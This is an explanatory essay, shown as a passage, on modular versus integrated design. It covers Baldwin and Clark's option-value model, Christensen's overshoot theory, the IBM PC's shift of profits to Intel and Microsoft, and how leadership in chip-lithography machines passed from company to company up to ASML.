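*Valuing modularity as a real option* (Gamba and Fusari, 2009) points out that designers can use splitting and substitution in any design, but the other four operators require one that is already modular. Baldwin had hoped that engineers would plan their work with these operators, but hardly anyone did, and she later called them "a bust" as a theory of how designs develop. People tend to change several parts of a system together, because one change may be worthless without another.

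### The value of a module

Baldwin and Clark's formula for the net option value of a module is

$$V=\max_k\left[\sigma\sqrt{n}\;Q(k)-C(n)\,k-Z\right].$$

- $n$ is the number of design tasks in the module, a measure of its complexity.
- $\sigma$ is its technical potential, meaning how widely the results of redesigning a single task vary. The standard deviation for the whole module is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$.
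- $k$ is the number of separate attempts to design a better version.
- $Q(k)$ is the expected value of the best of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). If every draw is negative, the result counts as zero, because the owner keeps the old module.
- $C(n)$ is the cost of one attempt.
- $Z$ is the cost of the changes that a new version forces on other modules. It is zero for a module whose inner workings do not affect the rest of the system.

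The symbol $\max_k$ means that designers choose the number of attempts with the highest net value. If that value is negative, they leave the module unchanged. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) values a whole system by adding up the values of its modules and subtracting the cost of creating the modular architecture.

If $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ is 100 for an integrated system, one attempt to redesign the system is worth about 40 before costs, since $Q(1)$ is about 0.4. Redesigning is worth something even though the average attempt is no better than the existing system, because the owner can discard the failures.

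If the system is split into four equal, independent modules, each has a quarter of the tasks, so its standard deviation is 100/√4, or 50. One attempt at each module is worth 4 × 50 × 0.4, or about 80 in total. $Q(2)$ is about 0.68, so two attempts at each module are worth about 136 in total, compared with 68 for two attempts at the whole system.

The next table adds invented costs of 24 for each attempt at the whole system and 6 for each attempt at a module. A round of four module attempts therefore costs as much as one attempt at the whole system.

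| Attempts at each design | Integrated system, before costs | Four modules, before costs | Integrated system, after costs | Four modules, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 80 | 16 | 56 |
| 2 | 68 | 136 | 20 | 88 |
| 3 | 89 | 178 | 17 | 106 |
| 4 | 105 | 209 | 9 | 113 |
| 5 | 117 | 234 | −3 | 114 |
| 6 | 127 | 254 | −17 | 110 |

The maker of the integrated system should stop after two attempts, for a net value of 20. The modular maker should try each module five times, for a net value of 114. Splitting the system therefore makes more experiments worthwhile and each round more valuable. In a thought experiment based on the System/360, Baldwin and Clark found that a modular system could be worth at least 25 times as much as a comparable integrated one.

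These figures leave out the performance a product loses by using fixed interfaces. With one attempt at each part and no development costs, the modular system is worth 40 more, so integration is better if the performance loss exceeds 40. With the costs in the table and the best number of attempts for each design, integration is better only if the performance loss and the cost of writing the design rules together exceed 94.

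That threshold falls quickly when there is less room for improvement. If the standard deviation for the whole system is 50 instead of 100 and costs stay the same, redesigning the integrated system is never worthwhile. The modular system is worth only 20, so a performance loss of more than 20 makes integration better. In the original example, the best net value for a single module is about 28, so redesigning a module is not worthwhile if the changes it forces elsewhere, $Z$, cost 30.

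A modular product that starts behind can also catch up. Suppose the interfaces reduce performance by 100, and both makers repeat their best development program for each new generation. After one generation, the modular product is slightly behind, at 14 to 20. After two, it leads 128 to 40. This assumes the loss stays the same and each generation offers as much room for improvement as the one before.

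Christensen's account gives little weight to the possibility that a modular product improves faster than an integrated one. A modular product with a constant performance penalty can win only after customers have enough performance, but one that improves faster can overtake the integrated product while customers still want more.

### Where the model can fail

Baldwin and Clark assumed that the modules' results are independent. If all four modules in the example instead always succeed or fail together, and the standard deviation for the whole system stays at 100, one attempt at each module is worth 40 in total, the same as one attempt at the integrated system. If the correlation between modules is 0.5, the total is about 50.

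Rodrigues and Armada (2005), in *The Valuation of Modular Projects*, also find no reason to split a system whose modules are perfectly correlated and equally risky, unless the modules are cheaper or more valuable. They add that much of the apparent value of splitting comes from having a second design to choose from. A company could get that benefit by developing two integrated systems and picking the better one.

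The formula also adds the modules' values together, which assumes that a better disk drive is worth the same whatever processor the customer owns. In practice, a faster drive may be useless until a faster processor can handle its data. If each improvement helps only when the other is present, engineers who test them one at a time will reject both.

The design rules have to be right even when the modules' results are independent and their values are additive. If the architects miss an interaction, parts that pass their own tests can fail together, as drive makers risked when they adopted magneto-resistive heads. Baldwin warns against dividing a system before engineers understand how its parts affect one another. But the rules don't have to be perfect, because the new options can compensate for some loss of value, as Rodrigues and Armada note. A company that waits for a flawless division may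 therefore wait too long.

The hardest part of using the formula is estimating $\sigma$. A trader can estimate a share's volatility from its past prices, but most designs have no such record. Practitioners kept asking Baldwin, "where do we get sigma?", and after 15 years she concluded that for many technologies there was no reliable way to estimate it. The 25-fold advantage therefore illustrates how modularity can create value without measuring how much value the System/360's modularity created.

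Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues tested the model on a small scale in *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design*. They applied it to KWIC, an indexing program that the computer scientist David Parnas had used to compare ways of dividing up software, and their results agreed with his conclusions. This is some evidence that the model captures what good designers already know, but it does not show that the model can make forecasts, because Parnas had published his conclusions decades earlier.

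### Essential steps and optional parts

Baldwin dropped the probability estimates in her later work. *Design Rules, Volume 2* (Baldwin, 2024) instead classifies technologies by how strongly their parts depend on one another. Her 2017 draft of this theory contrasts step processes, such as steelmaking, with platforms, such as computers.

In a step process every step is essential, so the slowest one limits total output. If $q_i$ is the capacity of step $i$, total capacity is $\min(q_1,\ldots,q_N)$. A plant with steps that can handle 100, 100 and 60 tons a day produces 60. If one step is unreliable, its bad days hold up all the others. Close coordination also saves money. Steelmakers cut costs by moving molten iron straight from the blast furnace to the next stage, instead of running the stages separately. Baldwin argues that such processes favor a single company with direct control over every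 step.

A platform combines a core that users need with optional additions. Its value depends on the best version of each addition, so unpredictable results can help. If ten companies design a new disk drive and nine fail, users buy the tenth. Modular designs and many independent suppliers therefore suit platforms.

Most industries involve some of each, and companies have to choose how much efficiency to give up for flexibility. Baldwin's example is the American car industry in the 1920s. Ford set up its factories to produce a smooth flow of nearly identical cars at very low cost. General Motors ran less efficient factories and charged more, but it beat Ford by offering a range of cars with new features every year.

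These buyers paid extra for better cars. That is hard to reconcile with the explanation Christensen might give, that Ford's basic car already had all the performance buyers would pay for, so they turned to convenience and variety. Baldwin's theory doesn't require products to overshoot what buyers need. It implies that modular designs do well whenever the value of choosing among improvements exceeds the cost of keeping the parts separate.

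### Were mainframes good enough?

Outside companies were selling memory for the System/360 by the early 1970s, although Christensen and Raynor thought no independent company could have supplied parts such as memory to the early mainframe makers. This fits Christensen's theory only if mainframes had become good enough for most customers by then.

Indirect evidence suggests that customers wanted more performance. One of the System/360's main attractions was that customers could move to a larger machine without rewriting their programs, which matters mostly to those who expect to need one. Customers also bought other companies' drives, which were often faster than IBM's, though their lower price accounts for some of those sales. The disk capacity of a typical mainframe was still growing in the late 1970s.

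The cost of software explains the System/360's success better than overshoot does. Customers had spent years writing programs, and a faster computer that couldn't run them was of limited use. IBM improved compatibility by setting fixed interfaces, so a modular design won by supplying what customers lacked. A defender of Christensen could count compatibility as part of a computer's performance and say it was not yet good enough, but by Christensen's rule an integrated design should then have won.

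His account better fits what was inside the machines. The System/360 was modular where one box connected to another, but IBM itself developed much of what was inside the boxes, including new storage, memory and circuit technology. Outside suppliers first sold equipment that plugged into the computer, and sold processors last. This order fits Christensen and Raynor's conditions for a workable interface, since the connection to a tape drive is much easier to specify than the connections among a processor's circuits. Baldwin makes a similar point about later computers, whose microprocessors and memory chips remained highly integrated even as the overall systems became more modular.

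The most demanding customers also behaved as Christensen would expect. In 1964 Control Data introduced the 6600, a computer for scientific laboratories. It was incompatible with IBM's machines. Its engineers designed the circuits, packaging and cooling together for speed, and it was the world's fastest computer for several years.

Most other customers chose a modular design from a vertically integrated company. IBM could impose common rules on processors, drives and software because it made all of them, and it kept most of the market for years after outsiders began using those rules. Most of its managers still thought that inviting competitors in was a bad way to build a business. In the late 1970s two of them, William Lowe and Don Estridge, began to disagree, and their view shaped the IBM PC.

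## The personal computer and the move of profits to Intel and Microsoft

When Lowe and Estridge planned the IBM PC in 1980, a large computer company typically designed its own machines and operating systems, often made its own chips, and sold everything through its own salespeople. Fifteen years later, a shopper could buy a Compaq computer with an Intel processor, a Microsoft operating system, and programs from several other companies.

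Andrew Grove, who ran Intel, illustrated this change with two diagrams in his 1996 book *Only the Paranoid Survive*, and Baldwin reproduces them. In the "before" diagram, IBM, Digital Equipment, Sperry Univac and Wang are vertical columns, each running from chips at the bottom to sales at the top. The "after" diagram has five horizontal layers: chips, computers, operating systems, application software, and sales and distribution. Different companies compete within each layer. Grove described a customer who picks one item from each layer, pays about $2,000 and takes them home, though "he might have trouble making them work".

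Grove admitted that he didn't know what had caused the change. He suggested to the Los Angeles Times in 1996 that industries start out vertical because someone has to supply a new service as a complete bundle, and become horizontal once they are big enough. Christensen instead attributes the change to overshoot.

### A computer built from other companies' parts

In 1980 IBM had about 40% of the world computer market but nothing to compete with the Apple II, according to *The IBM PC, Part 1* (2026), a history of the machine's launch. An internal study found that buying the parts for a personal computer through IBM's normal channels would cost more than the computer's target retail price. That July, Lowe told IBM's top managers that the company was incapable of building one and would have to put its name on somebody else's. Frank Cary, the chief executive, instead gave Lowe a separate unit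 that reported directly to him, and a year to get a product on sale. Lowe soon left for a promotion, and Estridge took over.

Estridge's team met the deadline by buying most of the parts. Disk drives came from Tandon, power supplies from Zenith, printers from Epson and the processor from Intel. IBM's own factories had to bid against outside suppliers. The team chose Intel's 8088 processor over the 8086. The 8088 worked on 16 bits of data at a time but exchanged only 8 at a time with the rest of the machine, which made the computer slower but let it use cheap support chips that were already common.

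IBM first wanted to use CP/M, a popular operating system from Digital Research. Talks with that company went badly, so IBM turned to Microsoft, then a small firm known for its versions of the programming language BASIC. Microsoft licensed a near-copy of CP/M from Seattle Computer Products, and in July 1981 bought all rights to it for $50,000. IBM had not asked for an exclusive license, so Microsoft could sell the same system to IBM's competitors under the name MS-DOS.

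IBM also published the machine's circuit diagrams and the source code of its built-in software in a reference manual, according to Microsoft's *Why do we all use Wintel machines these days?* According to InformIT's *PC Components, Features, and System Design*, IBM could not patent most of the hardware because its engineers had used parts that anyone could buy. But copyright did protect the BIOS, the built-in program that starts the computer and passes instructions between the operating system and the hardware.

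Compaq got around the copyright by having one group of engineers study IBM's code and describe what it did, while another group, who had never seen the code, wrote a new program from the description. Other firms did the same and sold the resulting chips to any manufacturer. By March 1983 there were more than 20 "clones", computers that could run the IBM PC's software. Buyers often tested a clone with the Lotus 1-2-3 spreadsheet and Microsoft's Flight Simulator, which bypassed the operating system and controlled the hardware directly. A clone maker therefore had to copy how IBM's machine behaved, including details that no published interface covered.

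### The conservation of attractive profits

*Skate to Where the Money Will Be* (Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden, 2001) presented IBM's decision to outsource the PC's operating system and processor as a famous mistake. By its account, IBM had 70% of the mainframe market and 95% of its profits at the time. Intel and Microsoft then captured most of the computer industry's profits, and IBM entered a decade of decline. Christensen gave similar figures for General Motors, which in its best years had 55% of the car market and 80% of the profits.

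In 2003, Christensen and Raynor stated the lesson as the law of conservation of attractive profits, and Stratechery's *Netflix and the Conservation of Attractive Profits* quotes their formal statement. Under the law, a value chain must combine modular and interdependent architectures to "optimize the performance of what is not good enough". When modularity and commoditization remove attractive profits at one stage, the opportunity to earn them with proprietary products "will usually emerge at an adjacent stage". Commoditization here means that a supplier can no longer charge more for a better or different product. Despite its name, the law does not require total profits to stay the same, and "usually" allows exceptions.

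In Christensen's account of the PC, the processor limited the computer's performance, so Intel's engineers needed the freedom to redesign the whole chip whenever that made it faster. Computer makers then had to fit the rest of the machine around Intel's chip. Asymco's *Law of conservation of modularity* extends this to any boundary in a value chain, saying that one side has to conform so that engineers can optimize the other.

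Christensen gave the example of a programmer who asks Microsoft to change 25 lines of Windows so an application will run better. Microsoft refuses because the change might break something elsewhere, so the programmer has to work around Windows. Linux is a modular operating system whose code anyone may alter, so the programmer can change it to suit the application.

In the 2004 talk on Asymco, Christensen imagined a Compaq engineer whose boss wants a better computer than Dell's. The engineer can add a faster processor or a bigger disk drive, but Dell can buy the same parts from the same suppliers, so Compaq cannot charge extra for long. The processor's supplier, however, has something its customers can't copy. Christensen concluded that profits had been moving from the design and assembly of computers, which IBM had kept, to the parts it had handed over to other companies.

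### What the figures show

Baldwin, Michael Jacobides and Reza Dizaji measured the shift independently, by dividing the stock market value of computer companies among the industry's layers.

| Year | Leading companies by market value | Integrated makers and specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | IBM, with more than half the industry's value | The next four places also went to integrated makers: Hitachi, NEC, Hewlett-Packard and Digital |
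| 1990 | IBM still first, Microsoft fifth, Intel sixth | Integrated makers still dominated, but packaged software had passed 10% of total value |
| 1995 | Microsoft, IBM, Intel | Specialized layers held about three-quarters of total value |
| 2000 | Cisco first, IBM fifth | No vertically integrated makers remained among the leaders |

These figures confirm that value moved to specialists, and that Intel and Microsoft had gained the most by 1995. They are a weaker measure of profits, because share prices also depend on expected growth, and the figures for 2000 come from the height of the internet stock bubble.

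One weakness in Christensen's comparison is that IBM's 95% was a share of mainframe profits, while the profits that went to Intel and Microsoft came largely from a new market. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson argue in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (2012) that the serious challenge to IBM's mainframes came roughly a decade after the PC decision, and more from makers of minicomputers and workstations than from PC companies. If so, IBM gave up a large share of a growing business by buying in the processor and operating system, but that did not cause most of its later decline.

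### The "prematurely modular" PC

By Christensen's account, the PC was not good enough when it won. The original IBM PC was already selling as well as Apple's and Tandy's computers in 1983, a year before an IBM PC first used Intel's 286 chip, which Christensen remembered as too slow for word processing. The original PC also crashed often, which he blamed on its "prematurely modular" design. IBM's engineers had given up some speed to use standard support chips. By Christensen's rule, that choice should have lost IBM the market.

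The Macintosh is a poor test because Apple introduced it only in 1984, when the IBM PC already had a large stock of programs, so customers were not comparing the two designs on equal terms. The IBM PC's earlier rivals were also fairly modular. According to Bresnahan and colleagues, most suppliers of chips, operating systems and disk drives were separate companies before IBM arrived. Customers in 1981 had no highly integrated small computer that was clearly better than the IBM PC.

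Christensen's theory has trouble explaining why integrated designs didn't dominate early personal computers. The machines of the late 1970s were slow and unreliable, and the theory predicts that integrated designs win under those conditions. Hobbyists and small firms built them from standard parts instead, probably because few of them could afford to develop a processor. The IBM PC could also address a megabyte of memory, compared with 64 kilobytes for most 8-bit machines, because IBM had bought a newer processor. Baldwin and Clark's model predicts this advantage for a modular design.

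The same slow word processing supports opposite predictions, depending on which part wasn't good enough. If the computer fell short, an integrated computer should win, but if the processor fell short, as a defender of Christensen could say, the conservation of attractive profits predicts a modular computer around an integrated chip. An engineer could settle this in advance by measuring how much a better chip speeds up the machine, and how much a better arrangement of the existing chips does. Christensen's talk doesn't include these measurements.

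The theory did better at forecasting the market for mobile processors. Christensen argued that the limiting product in mobile devices was the device itself, so its maker would want a processor adapted to it and would have no use for a standard Intel chip. Stratechery credits him with explaining Intel's failure in phones four years before the iPhone. His view of desktop computers has held up less well. He thought Intel's chips had exceeded office workers' needs by 2004, which should have made them a commodity, but Intel still earned large profits from PC processors in the late 2010s.

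### Compatibility, brand and contracts

Network effects explain those lasting profits better. Each new program for MS-DOS and Intel processors made compatible computers more useful, and each new owner gave programmers another reason to write for those computers. The programs depended on the operating system and the processor's instruction set, so a customer could switch from IBM to Compaq and keep the software, but could not easily leave Microsoft or Intel. *The Global Political Economy of Wintelism* describes the two companies' standards as "the rules of the game" for every firm entering the industry.

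This fits Baldwin's argument that profits in such a system go to whoever owns a component that is both essential and unique, which she calls a strategic bottleneck. This component need not be the one that limits performance, and MS-DOS is the clearest example. It was a $50,000 near-copy of CP/M, and it seems very unlikely that its technical quality limited computers' performance or that Microsoft's profits came from optimizing it.

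An integrated design was evidently not enough to make a component profitable. Memory chips were as essential to a PC as the processor and were also highly integrated inside. Intel made both. In an extract from his book on Penguin Random House's website, Grove recalls that Japanese competition forced Intel out of memory in the mid-1980s and into the processor business that made its fortune. A computer maker could replace one company's memory chips with another's, but a different processor might not run its customers' programs. Christensen could answer that processors limited performance more than memory did, though early PC users were short of both processing power and memory.

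IBM's brand mattered most at the beginning. Martin Alpert, who ran a small technology company in Cleveland, bet his business on add-ons for the PC, since buyers "figured they couldn't go wrong because it was IBM". Many suppliers made the same bet, and their products gave customers another reason to choose the PC. But the brand did not stop customers from buying clones once the clones ran the same programs.

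The terms of the Microsoft contract clearly helped the clone makers, since IBM could have denied them its operating system if its license had been exclusive. An exclusive license would probably have only delayed the clones, because MS-DOS was itself an imitation and Compaq had shown that it could legally reproduce the BIOS. The terms also helped MS-DOS beat CP/M. Microsoft charged IBM a flat fee, while Digital Research wanted a royalty on every copy, so IBM sold CP/M for $240, six times the price of Microsoft's system.

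A new standard for business computers was about to form, and Bresnahan and colleagues argue that IBM could enter in time only by working with the best existing suppliers. They therefore don't think buying from outsiders was the mistake. IBM succeeded at first. By 1984 its PC division had more than $4 billion in revenue and would have been the world's third-largest computer company if it had been independent.

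In their account, IBM lost control of the standard because the PC division shared a reputation and customers with the mainframe business. When the cheap PCjr flopped and another model suffered from a supplier's faulty disk drives, mainframe managers complained that the PC was damaging IBM's name for reliability. IBM's salespeople resented losing commissions to retailers such as Sears. After top management ended the division's independence in 1985, its new products arrived later and at higher prices. Compaq sold the first computer with Intel's 386 processor. IBM later introduced a partly proprietary design, the PS/2, but the rest of the industry did not adopt it.

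Bresnahan and colleagues think that if IBM had kept its lead, it might have earned the kind of profits from the PC's hardware design that Intel earned from processors, though they concede that nobody can say with confidence what would have happened. If they are right, the modular design allowed profits to move to Intel and Microsoft but did not make the move inevitable. Christensen explains convincingly why assembling clones was a poor business, but control of the parts that programs depended on better explains which companies profited most.

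### A simulated computer industry

The PC also changed which companies made chips. IBM began making its own in the transistor era and continued with integrated circuits, but then bought microprocessors from Intel. *Vertical Integration and Dis-integration of Computer Firms* (Malerba, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) offers an explanation that doesn't involve overshoot. It uses a "history-friendly" simulation to test whether a few plausible causes could together produce this pattern, without trying to match historical figures.

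The simulation covers 250 quarters and starts with 12 computer makers, all of which buy their chips. Companies spend their profits on research, and the best products tend to win more customers. New chip companies enter with integrated circuits in quarter 40 and microprocessors in quarter 120. A computer maker that produces its own chips gets slightly more from its chip research, because it can fit the chips to its machines. With the settings used in the main simulation, its odds of starting to make chips are

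$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\min\left(\frac{A}{20},\,1\right)\times\frac{q}{q_C}$$

where $P$ is the probability, $A$ is the age of the chip technology in quarters, $q$ is the number of computers the company sells and $q_C$ is the number of chips the largest chip company sells. For a computer maker half the size of that chip company, the probability is about 9% when the technology is a year old and 33% after five years. If sales to other industries make the chip company ten times larger, the 33% falls to about 5%. A company that already makes chips becomes more likely to stop as the best chips on the market pull ahead of its own.

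Averaged over 100 runs, the model reproduces the main events. One mainframe maker grows dominant, makes its own chips through the first two eras and gives them up when microprocessors arrive. Most PC makers never start. Malerba and colleagues then changed one assumption at a time:

- Without customers for chips outside the computer industry, the mainframe maker soon returns to making its own, and PC makers often do the same.
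- If microprocessors are a smaller improvement on earlier chips, the mainframe maker never stops.
- If mainframe customers are less loyal to their existing supplier, no company becomes dominant and few make chips.
- Removing customers' loyalty to chip suppliers makes little difference to who makes chips.

Customers in this model always prefer a better computer, so they never have more performance than they can use. The industry still splits into layers, because chip makers also sell to makers of telephones, cars and other products, and those sales pay for research that a computer company can't match. Grove's remark about size fits this result. In the model, computer companies are more likely to produce their own chips when the technology is mature, which is almost the reverse of what Christensen predicted.

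The model shows that such an explanation is possible but can't establish that the explanation is correct. Malerba and colleagues chose settings to fit the history, including an outside market with 8 groups of buyers for integrated circuits and 1,050 for microprocessors. They also treated IBM's PC business as a separate new company, which leaves out the internal conflict that Bresnahan and colleagues emphasize. The simulation is also about who makes the chips and does not compare integrated and modular product designs.

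### Apple's processors for the Mac

In some runs, a few computer makers start producing chips again near the end, once microprocessors have matured. Apple did something similar in 2020, when it began replacing the Intel processors in its Macs with its own. In Apple's design, the main and graphics processors share one pool of memory, and Apple designs the chip, operating system and computer to work together. The first laptops with Apple's chips were faster than the Intel models they replaced and ran longer on a battery.

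Apple's switch from Intel's chips to its own in the Mac fits Christensen's theory if battery life and heat had become the limits on a thin laptop, as he thought they were on a handheld device. The simulation suggests that Apple's size mattered, since it already designed chips for its phones and could spread the cost over far more devices than it sold as Macs. A simpler motive was that Intel had fallen years behind schedule with new manufacturing methods, and every delay held up the Mac.

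The return to integration was partial. Apple licenses its instruction set from Arm, a British chip design company, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips. Most other computer companies still buy processors that their competitors can also buy.

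## Chip-printing machines and changes in how parts fit together

TSMC and other chipmakers print circuits onto thin silicon disks called wafers, using machines that engineers used to call photolithographic aligners. The machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer called resist. The light chemically changes the resist it hits, so the chipmaker can strip that resist away and then etch the silicon beneath or add new material there. A chip of the 1980s could need twenty rounds of this process, and each layer had to line up precisely with the one below.

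Chipmakers want an aligner that prints fine features, ruins few wafers and works fast. Each of these depends on more than one part. A good lens still blurs the pattern if the machine holds the wafer at the wrong height, and a fast stage (the platform that carries the wafer) helps little if the machine cannot track its position. Ulrich would call fineness, yield and speed global characteristics, which favor an integrated design.

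*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) uses the history of chip-printing machines to explain why experienced companies sometimes fail to match a rival's seemingly minor change. Clark later wrote *Design Rules* with Baldwin.

### Four kinds of innovation

Henderson and Clark sort innovations by whether engineers keep the core idea behind each component, and whether they keep the links between components.

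| | Same links between components | New links |
|---|---|---|
| **Same core ideas** | Incremental: a ceiling fan with a better blade or a stronger motor | Architectural: a portable fan |
| **New core ideas** | Modular: a telephone with a digital dialing device in place of an analog one | Radical: central air conditioning |

A company that knows a lot about blades and motors from making large ceiling fans may still find a portable fan harder to add than it looks. The motor sits in the room beside the blade, and the housing has to be small and light, so motor size, blade shape and housing weight affect one another in ways that didn't matter in a ceiling fan.

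The categories are matters of degree. An architectural innovation often begins when a change to one component, such as its size, creates new interactions with the others. It can still severely damage an established company. Xerox invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier, but when rivals introduced smaller copiers in the 1970s, it took almost eight years to produce a competitive product and lost half its market share in that time.

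### Five generations of aligner

Henderson and Clark collected the research costs and sales of every aligner development project from 1962, when work on the first commercial machine began, to 1986. They interviewed more than a hundred people and sent each company's history back to the people who knew it best so they could correct it.

The basic technology hardly changed in those years, but the arrangement of the parts changed four times. This table shows shares of each generation's total sales through 1986, adjusted for inflation.

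| Generation | How it works | Leader | Share won by an earlier leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact aligner | The mask touches the wafer | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity aligner | A small gap separates mask and wafer | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanning projection aligner | Mirrors project the mask's image onto the wafer | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | A lens projects the image onto one area of the wafer at a time | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
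| Second-generation stepper | The lens is larger, and the machine aligns itself afresh at each area | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

The lead changed hands every time. The figures for the last generation are provisional, because those machines were still new in 1986.

### Kasper's proximity aligner

Kasper Instruments, founded in 1968, was supplying about half the market for contact aligners by 1973. Its designers were good at incremental innovation. In five years they cut the smallest feature their machines could print from 15 microns (thousandths of a millimeter) to 5.

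Contact aligners pressed the mask against the wafer, which could damage one and contaminate the other. A proximity aligner avoids this by leaving a gap between them, but the image is less sharp. In 1973, Kasper introduced the first contact aligner that could also work this way. Nearly half the machines Kasper sold from 1974 onward had the feature, but customers rarely used it.

The trouble was the mechanism that sets the gap between the mask and the wafer. In a contact aligner, it only holds them apart while the machine lines them up. The machine then presses them together, which makes them parallel, so small errors in the mechanism hardly matter. In a proximity aligner, the mechanism has to hold the mask at exactly the right height, and exactly parallel to the wafer, throughout the exposure. Its accuracy depends as much on how it connects to the rest of the machine as on its own design.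 Kasper treated the proximity aligner as a routine addition to its product line and made only slight changes to the old mechanism.

When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper's engineers blamed customers' errors in processing the wafers, which had been the usual cause of problems with contact aligners. Then Canon introduced a proximity aligner with a redesigned gap mechanism. A team at Kasper examined it by the standards they used for their own machines and called it "merely a copy", and the company left the industry in 1981.

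Kasper also struggled with automatic alignment and high-volume manufacturing, and its top management changed several times in the late 1970s. But GCA later made the same mistake about Nikon's stepper, which it first dismissed as a copy.

### Why engineers miss a new arrangement

Once an industry settles on one arrangement of parts, engineers stop comparing arrangements and work on improving the parts. Henderson and Clark argue that what a company knows about how the parts fit together then gets built into its communication channels, information filters and problem-solving habits. At a fan company, the motor and blade designers may meet every week because their parts affect each other. The control designers learn to ask about a motor's power and ignore what it is made of. Engineers who want a quieter fan start with the fit between motor and housing because that worked before.

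These habits save time while the arrangement of parts stays the same. When it changes, the motor and blade designers still meet but may discuss the wrong things. Engineers can easily mistake an architectural innovation for a variant of what they already make because its parts are familiar, whereas a radical innovation makes it clear that old knowledge is out of date.

People may not know what their habits depend on. Engineers at one carmaker used their usual method to design a hood in a new steel that allowed thinner panels, but the hood shook with the engine's vibrations. They discovered that nobody quite knew why the method had worked with ordinary steel.

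GCA shows how organizing work around fixed modules can hurt a company. It grouped its engineers by component, and they improved each component as far as they could. But much of Nikon's advantage came from how it fitted the optics to the rest of the machine, and few people at GCA were responsible for that. Dividing work by module makes improvements inside a module easier, but it also makes changes across modules harder to see. Baldwin and Clark's formula for a module's value leaves out this drawback. A company that assigns each part of an AI system to a separate team could run the same risk.

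The evidence for this mechanism is mostly retrospective. Clark had formed the idea in other industries, and he and Henderson chose to study aligners partly because aligners offered several examples of it. *Value Creation in Innovation Ecosystems* (Adner and Kapoor, 2008) provides a broader check, with data on nine generations of chip-printing machines from 1962 to 2005. In their basic model, a company that had sold an earlier generation had a market share in the new generation about 45% smaller than that of an otherwise similar newcomer.

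That gap could have come from misunderstanding, or from established companies holding back to protect their existing sales, as Igami found in disk drives. Misunderstanding is more plausible here, because Henderson and Clark report that the established aligner makers nearly always invested heavily in the next generation.

### Companies that know more than they make

A company can buy a part from a supplier and still employ people who understand it. *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (Brusoni and Prencipe, 2001) argues that decisions about what to make and what to know are separate. Its example is Fujitsu, which bought many of its disk drive parts from suppliers but continued to research them in its own laboratories. When magneto-resistive heads arrived, Fujitsu avoided the modularity trap that caught other drive makers. Christensen doesn't list Fujitsu among the leaders in those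 heads, however, so it's unclear how successful it was.

Prencipe (2000) found that aircraft engine makers keep a deep understanding of control-system components that other companies produce, because they have to specify, test and integrate them. Brusoni, Prencipe and Keith Pavitt explain in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm* (2001) that this extra knowledge helps companies cope when technologies advance at different speeds or parts interact unexpectedly. The change in engine controls from hydraulic and mechanical devices to digital electronics made such unexpected interactions likely.

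This is a good answer to the claim that buying parts must leave a company ignorant of them, but it answers Henderson and Clark less well, because knowing about parts differs from knowing how they fit together. Kasper understood its gap mechanism well enough for a contact aligner but still misjudged what a proximity aligner needed. Extra knowledge of parts protects a company only if someone has the job of studying how they fit together.

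### ASML's rise

Nikon and Canon together held 70 to 75% of the world market from the mid-1980s until about 1995. Both made their own lenses, while GCA had bought its lenses from the German company Zeiss. Their success fits Christensen's prediction for a product that is not yet good enough. However, they also benefited from selling to Japanese chipmakers, which dominated the memory chip market in the 1980s.

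ASML, a Dutch company that began as a Philips spin-off in 1984, then overtook them. Chuma (2006), in *Increasing complexity and limits of organization in the microlithography industry*, set out to explain how. The study builds on interviews at all three companies, which Chuma and Aoshima, in *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership* (2003), had used to test several explanations. They give these shares of the world market:

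| Year | ASML | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 14% | 45% | 29% |
| 1997 | 20% | 43% | 25% |
| 1999 | 29% | 35% | 23% |
| 2000 | 30% | 36% | 21% |
| 2002, first half | 45% | 31% | 20% |

Part of the last jump came from ASML's purchase of an American competitor, SVGL, which would have raised its share in 2000 to 37%.

ASML's machine was the most modular of the three. A customer could pull out the wafer stage, clean it and put it back, and the machine would recalibrate itself in half an hour. ASML introduced the machine's body in 1991 and kept it through the rest of the decade, even as it changed the light source. It assembled each machine from 10 or 11 major units, while Canon used 20 to 25. ASML's suppliers tested most units on a bare version of the machine before delivery, and ASML's own assembly and testing added less than 10% of the value.

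The finished machine was still far from a set of interchangeable parts, and Chuma and Aoshima call it the "ultimate integral machine". Its tolerances were tighter than anyone could achieve in the separate units, so a machine could be inaccurate even if every unit had passed its own tests. Even small differences in wiring and piping could affect accuracy. ASML needed a total of 44 to 70 days to assemble a machine, tune it and set it up at the customer's factory, while Nikon needed 76 to 120. The interfaces did not meet Christensen and Raynor's condition of predictability.

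Chuma argues that even an incomplete modular design helped ASML, because it gave engineers at different companies a common picture of the machine while they were still developing it. He calls this benefit "interim modularity". It mattered more in the 1990s because machine makers could no longer improve results by themselves. The smallest feature a machine can print is roughly

$$R = k_1\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

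where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $NA$ (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and $k_1$ depends on the illumination, the mask, the resist and the chipmaker's process. In 1998 ASML sold a machine with a 193-nanometer laser and an $NA$ of 0.60 that could print features of 150 nanometers. In 2004 it sold one with the same kind of laser and an $NA$ of 0.93 that reached 65. The better lens accounts for an improvement to about 97 nanometers. The rest came from lowering $k_1$ from 0.47 to 0.31, which required work with companies that made masks, resists and chips.

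IMEC, a research institute in Belgium, was a good place for ASML to do that work. ASML installed early versions of its machines there, and resist makers and chipmakers such as Intel and Texas Instruments tried them out. From the mid-1990s, ASML and its partners published many more conference papers with outside companies, while Nikon and Canon still wrote most of theirs alone. This collaboration is only indirect evidence for interim modularity, because companies can collaborate for many reasons besides the design of the machine.

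### Did a modular machine win too early?

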